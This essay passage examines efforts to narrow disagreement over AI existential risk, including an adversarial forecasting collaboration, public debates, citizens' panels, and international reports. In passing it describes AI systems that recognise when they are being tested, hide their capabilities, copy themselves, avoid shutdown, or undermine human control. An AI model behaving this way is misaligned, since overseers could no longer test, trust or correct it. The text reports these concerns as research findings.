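In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a format that met several of the participants' complaints. It recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about one. They had eight weeks to find out why they disagreed, and they focused on a single subject and had video calls. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the medians.

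| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI will exceed people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| When AI will replace people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

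The medians moved slightly closer together, but many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their views. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had helped find the worried experts, so this group may have been more worried than experts in general.

The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main problem. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, which the worried group had put first in its own summary.

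The estimated risk depends heavily on that claim. Five independent events that each have a 50% chance will all happen about 3% of the time. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore about 3% if the catastrophe requires all five, but about 97% if safety does. Two people could agree on the chance of each event and still give very different estimates of the risk, because they disagree about whether catastrophe or safety requires all of them.

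The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the sceptic gives a "yes" a 10% chance and the worried expert gives it 50%.

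| | Sceptic's estimate of catastrophe | Worried expert's estimate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 1% | 25% | 24.0 |
| If they do not | 0.02% | 15% | 15.0 |

Each person's estimate today is the average of their two later estimates, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For the worried expert, half of 25% plus half of 15% makes 20%. Neither person expects their estimate to change on average, but they disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so at least one of them is wrong and will probably have to change their estimate. If the true chance is 30%, halfway between theirs, the expected difference between their estimates falls from 19.9 percentage points to 17.7.

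The example also shows that "closer" can mean two things. After a "yes", the gap between the two estimates grows in percentage points but shrinks as a ratio, with the worried expert's estimate going from about 170 times the sceptic's to 25 times. The sceptic has changed his mind far more, although a chart in percentage points would hardly show it.

In the real project, one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the difference, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. Worried experts would learn most from progress in alignment research, whereas sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or of real AI systems seeking power. Evidence that persuaded one group would therefore often not persuade the other, which helps to explain why supporters and critics so often seem to be answering different questions.

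As the table of medians shows, both groups thought AI would almost certainly surpass people at most economically important work this century, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and that society would respond to danger. The worried experts started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

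The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader commented that worried people need such arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another replied that this does not make the arguments more reliable, and that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Both readers can be right. A demonstration would help because it replaces a step in an argument with something people can observe, and the sceptics had said that demonstrations would shift their views.

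After eight weeks of the serious debate Russell had hoped to find, the two groups still disagreed by a factor of more than 150, so better debate may not produce agreement. But they could now say which evidence would matter and which popular subjects, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, hardly did.

Such results are common when scholars work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of people in various fields who had done so, reports that about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% called it complicated. They rarely abandoned their theories but often gained a more nuanced view of the problem. Most of them could at least test their theories together, whereas nobody can yet test predictions about the year 2100.

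### A debate in a concert hall

Few people can spend 80 hours on a question, but a public debate takes only an evening and makes each side answer the other in front of undecided listeners. On 22 June 2023 the Canadian organisation Munk Debates held one in Toronto on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Bengio and Tegmark as speakers for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, as speakers against it.

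The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained support won. At the start, 67% supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of three percentage points against the motion. LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against it, therefore won, although about 64% of the voters still supported it.

The swing is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. If 50% of the motion's opponents and 44% of its supporters had answered the email, support would have fallen from 67% to 64% even if nobody had changed their mind.

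The motion also did not specify a probability, so two people who both put the risk at 5% could have voted on opposite sides. LeCun opposed it because he thought engineers would keep control of the machines more intelligent than people that he expected to come, while Mitchell opposed it because she thought such machines were a long way off. Their victory could not show which argument had persuaded anyone.

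The speakers also seem to have understood "threat" differently. LeCun took into account the work people will do to make AI safe and concluded that there was no threat, while Bengio and Tegmark said there was a threat and that people should therefore do the work. Two people who agree on the facts could likewise disagree about whether fire is a threat to a city, if only one of them takes the fire brigade into account. A moderator could have found out whether the two sides disagreed about the technology or about the people building it by asking how likely a catastrophe would be without further safety work, and how likely it would be with the work they expected.

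Errors can also spread after such an event. A sympathetic account of the debate attributed to Bengio a 10–50% estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected this in a comment on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and that he had got it by asking researchers at a workshop to raise their hands.

### A talk at Harvard

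A smaller event in March 2026 had better measurements. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions at the end.

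*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey that everyone in the audience could take before and after the event. In the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both times.

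The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median rose from 50% to 70%. The ranges were wide, so the median could jump 20 points when a few people near the middle moved up by one range. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| How much people had heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
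|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers changed their views the most, as expected of people hearing the arguments for the first time. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have better understood some of the objections, such as the idea that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. That is possible, but only two experts changed their answer.

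Self-selection is the biggest problem. People who attend an evening talk about a book with that title are not typical, and half of them thought the risk was around 50% or more before Soares spoke. The 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median of 5%, though the researchers were not asked to assume that AI development would continue unimpeded. The Harvard figures therefore show how people who were already interested responded, and are weak evidence of how the public would respond.

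The study had no comparison group either, so it can't separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of spending an hour with a confident speaker. Participants also became more sure of their answers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but people who fall for a bad argument also become more confident. Kestin and Soares were the event's moderator and speaker, and they list most of these limits themselves.

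An organiser could fix much of this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning volunteers to hear Soares, a critic such as LeCun, or both, and questioning them again a month later. If each audience moved towards whichever speaker it had heard, the Harvard result would reflect how talks persuade people in general. If people moved towards Soares even after hearing both, that would suggest his arguments were stronger, or at least that he was the better speaker.

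### Asking citizens

The people at Harvard and in Toronto chose to attend. Citizens' panels try to avoid this self-selection by inviting people at random and choosing a group that resembles the population. They also address a weakness of opinion polls, whose respondents may never have considered the question.

Belgium held a national citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty people, drawn by lot, met over three weekends to hear from experts, discuss what they had learned in small groups and write recommendations on the role of AI in Europe. They had time to learn, and the government had promised to listen. But negotiators had reached political agreement on the EU's main AI law in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The panel could still influence later policy, but it met too late to influence that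 law, the most important decision at the time.

A deliberative poll uses a larger group and measures opinions more carefully. The organisers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, prepare questions for a panel of experts, and then take the survey again. A comparison group of similar people, which the Harvard study lacked, answers both surveys without taking part in the discussions. If opinions change only among the participants, the discussions probably caused the change, rather than something in the news.

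In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a public deliberation for Meta on how AI chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, most participants accepted that a chatbot could act like a human, or use what someone had told it earlier, as long as users knew. A simple poll on whether people like human-like chatbots would have missed that condition. But Meta chose the subject and could ignore the results.

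In the same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the software sorted the voters into two groups of people with similar opinions.

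Anthropic favoured statements that both groups supported. Polis can measure this by multiplying the share of one group that agrees with a statement by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.18. If 70% of each group agree, it scores 0.49. The second statement scores higher even if the group with 90% agreement is far larger, so a majority can't outvote a minority by size alone.

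Anthropic turned the chosen statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and trained one model on the public's list and another on its own list. The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. In tests, the two models were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this exercise to the constitution of its commercial Claude models.

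So the public did change a real decision, though a small one. Polis does not let people reply to each other, so it collects opinions more than it supports deliberation. Choosing the statements that both groups liked also left out the subjects they disagreed on, which most need discussion. Neither Anthropic nor Meta asked whether it should build more powerful models, or how quickly. A company might fairly answer that a thousand randomly chosen people can't decide that for everyone. In that case, a legislature should put the question to a group like this and promise to respond to its answer.

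O'Donovan and colleagues, the University College London team that surveyed AI researchers, suggest starting the conversation with the risks that already worry the public. They think the present debate alienates people and discourages them from taking part. Since researchers and the British public named the same leading harms, the two groups could discuss these harms without one having to educate the other. The team also sees some urgency, because AI research is moving into companies that have reasons to be secretive.

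It is sensible to begin with the public's existing worries, because people are more likely to join a discussion about a problem they recognise, and they know things about it that researchers do not. But the public may not yet have noticed a serious risk, and a discussion limited to existing worries would give them no chance to. A panel could address this by letting members choose half of the agenda and asking experts with different opinions to propose the rest.

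The team's recommendation also has a different effect now than it would have had in the summer of 2024, when the researchers answered the survey. By September 2026 most American adults were telling pollsters they were concerned about human survival, so a dialogue that starts from the public's concerns now has to include that one, at least in the United States.

### Reports that many experts can accept

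International scientific reports are meant to give politicians a single account of the evidence, instead of rival lists of eminent supporters like those of 2015. Governments set up the International AI Safety Report for this purpose after the Bletchley summit.

The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February. A team of more than 30 people wrote it, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A later draft went to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had the final say over the content and made no policy recommendations.

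The contributors disagree strongly with one another elsewhere. The senior advisers included Russell and Hinton, but also Narayanan, who doubts that a superintelligence will soon transform society, and Dietterich, who had refused to answer the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kapoor and Kasirzadeh were among the writers. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed the text.

The report addresses an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in ineffective rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come first. A summary of the evidence can show legislators which claims are well supported, though it can't remove the dilemma. One well-supported finding is that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so tests before release may miss dangerous capabilities. This finding is harder for a legislator to dismiss than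 Bostrom's similar warning, which may seem like a philosopher's speculation, because the companies and several prominent sceptics have reviewed the report.

The obvious objection is that people with very different opinions can all accept a sentence if it is vague enough. The report's executive summary says it is plausible that AI progress could slow, continue at its recent pace or "accelerate dramatically" by 2030. LeCun, Narayanan and Amodei could all accept that, although they disagree about which is likely. Both groups in the forecasting project could agree that the probability of a catastrophe is "uncertain", although one group put it at 0.12% and the other at 20%.

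The writers can fairly reply that they should not claim to know what nobody knows, and the 2026 edition does use forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to make its scenarios more specific. They could also print the range of their own estimates next to each disputed claim, with the best reasons for a high figure and for a low one. Readers would then see how far the writers agree. Nobody would have to change their mind, though some governments and companies might find this awkward.

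Reports of this kind also go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December, the best models were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a lower standard than "reliably", but a politician who still relied on the February figure in December would have badly underestimated what AI could do.

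The second edition leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the first covered, to other groups, among them the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This division lets each group concentrate on what it knows, but it repeats the split between present and future harms that made the arguments of 2023 so bitter. A minister deciding whether money would do more good against biased hiring software or against loss of control will have to compare two documents by different groups.

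The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries, and they are to summarise the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss the panel's findings, and planned its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue corrects an obvious fault of the early AI summits, where many countries had no seat even though AI affects everyone. However, nearly 200 governments will find it harder to agree on anything specific.

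### Agreeing on research instead of policy

Scientists may agree more easily on what to study than on what governments should do. Singapore has built on this with an annual meeting on priorities for safety research. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of the May meeting. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Russell was on the steering committee.

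It addresses a problem close to Russell's original complaint. Singapore organised the meeting to encourage investment in safety research, so that it would keep pace with capabilities. The contributors argue that rivals can share much of this work with little or no loss of competitive advantage. If an American laboratory finds a better way to detect whether a model is hiding its capabilities, a Chinese one can use the method without gaining an advantage in the race. They therefore list problems that everyone has an interest in solving, such as designing tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

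This year the contributors added a fourth main area, societal resilience, to the three they had in 2025, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called for more work on resilience in November. The contributors also write that systems' ability to undermine human control has become a major challenge for safety testing. This is close to the kind of demonstration that the sceptics said in 2023 would change their minds, though they might not accept it until a model did something dangerous outside a test.

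The contributors call the consensus "not a policy document". That is why so many people could support it, but it is also its main weakness. The consensus does not address how fast companies should build more capable models, which is what Amodei, Sanders and the employees who signed the July letter were arguing about. The contributors admit that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and say developers need stronger incentives to use them. For child sexual abuse material, for instance, they consider the science fairly mature and say the obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. More research would not solve that problem, and a company can support all the listed research priorities without adopting any of those standards.

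### Britain's plan for the G20

In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

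The G20 includes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and it is small enough for real negotiation. But almost any government could sign a promise to keep humans in control, because the promise can mean very different things. One government might be satisfied if an official approves a list of 1,000 targets that an AI system has chosen. Another might want someone with enough time and information to reject any of those targets, which is what Wiener's argument about the off switch requires.

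Disclosure is a more promising area for progress because governments can define the requirements precisely. They could require a company to tell regulators within, say, three days if a model evades its safeguards, and to share the details with other countries. Everyone could then check who had complied. Disclosure would also supply evidence that sceptics and worried experts have said they need, and that companies have commercial reasons to withhold.

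In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British law on AI, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If he keeps to that order, the government most reluctant to sign could delay both the compact and British legislation.
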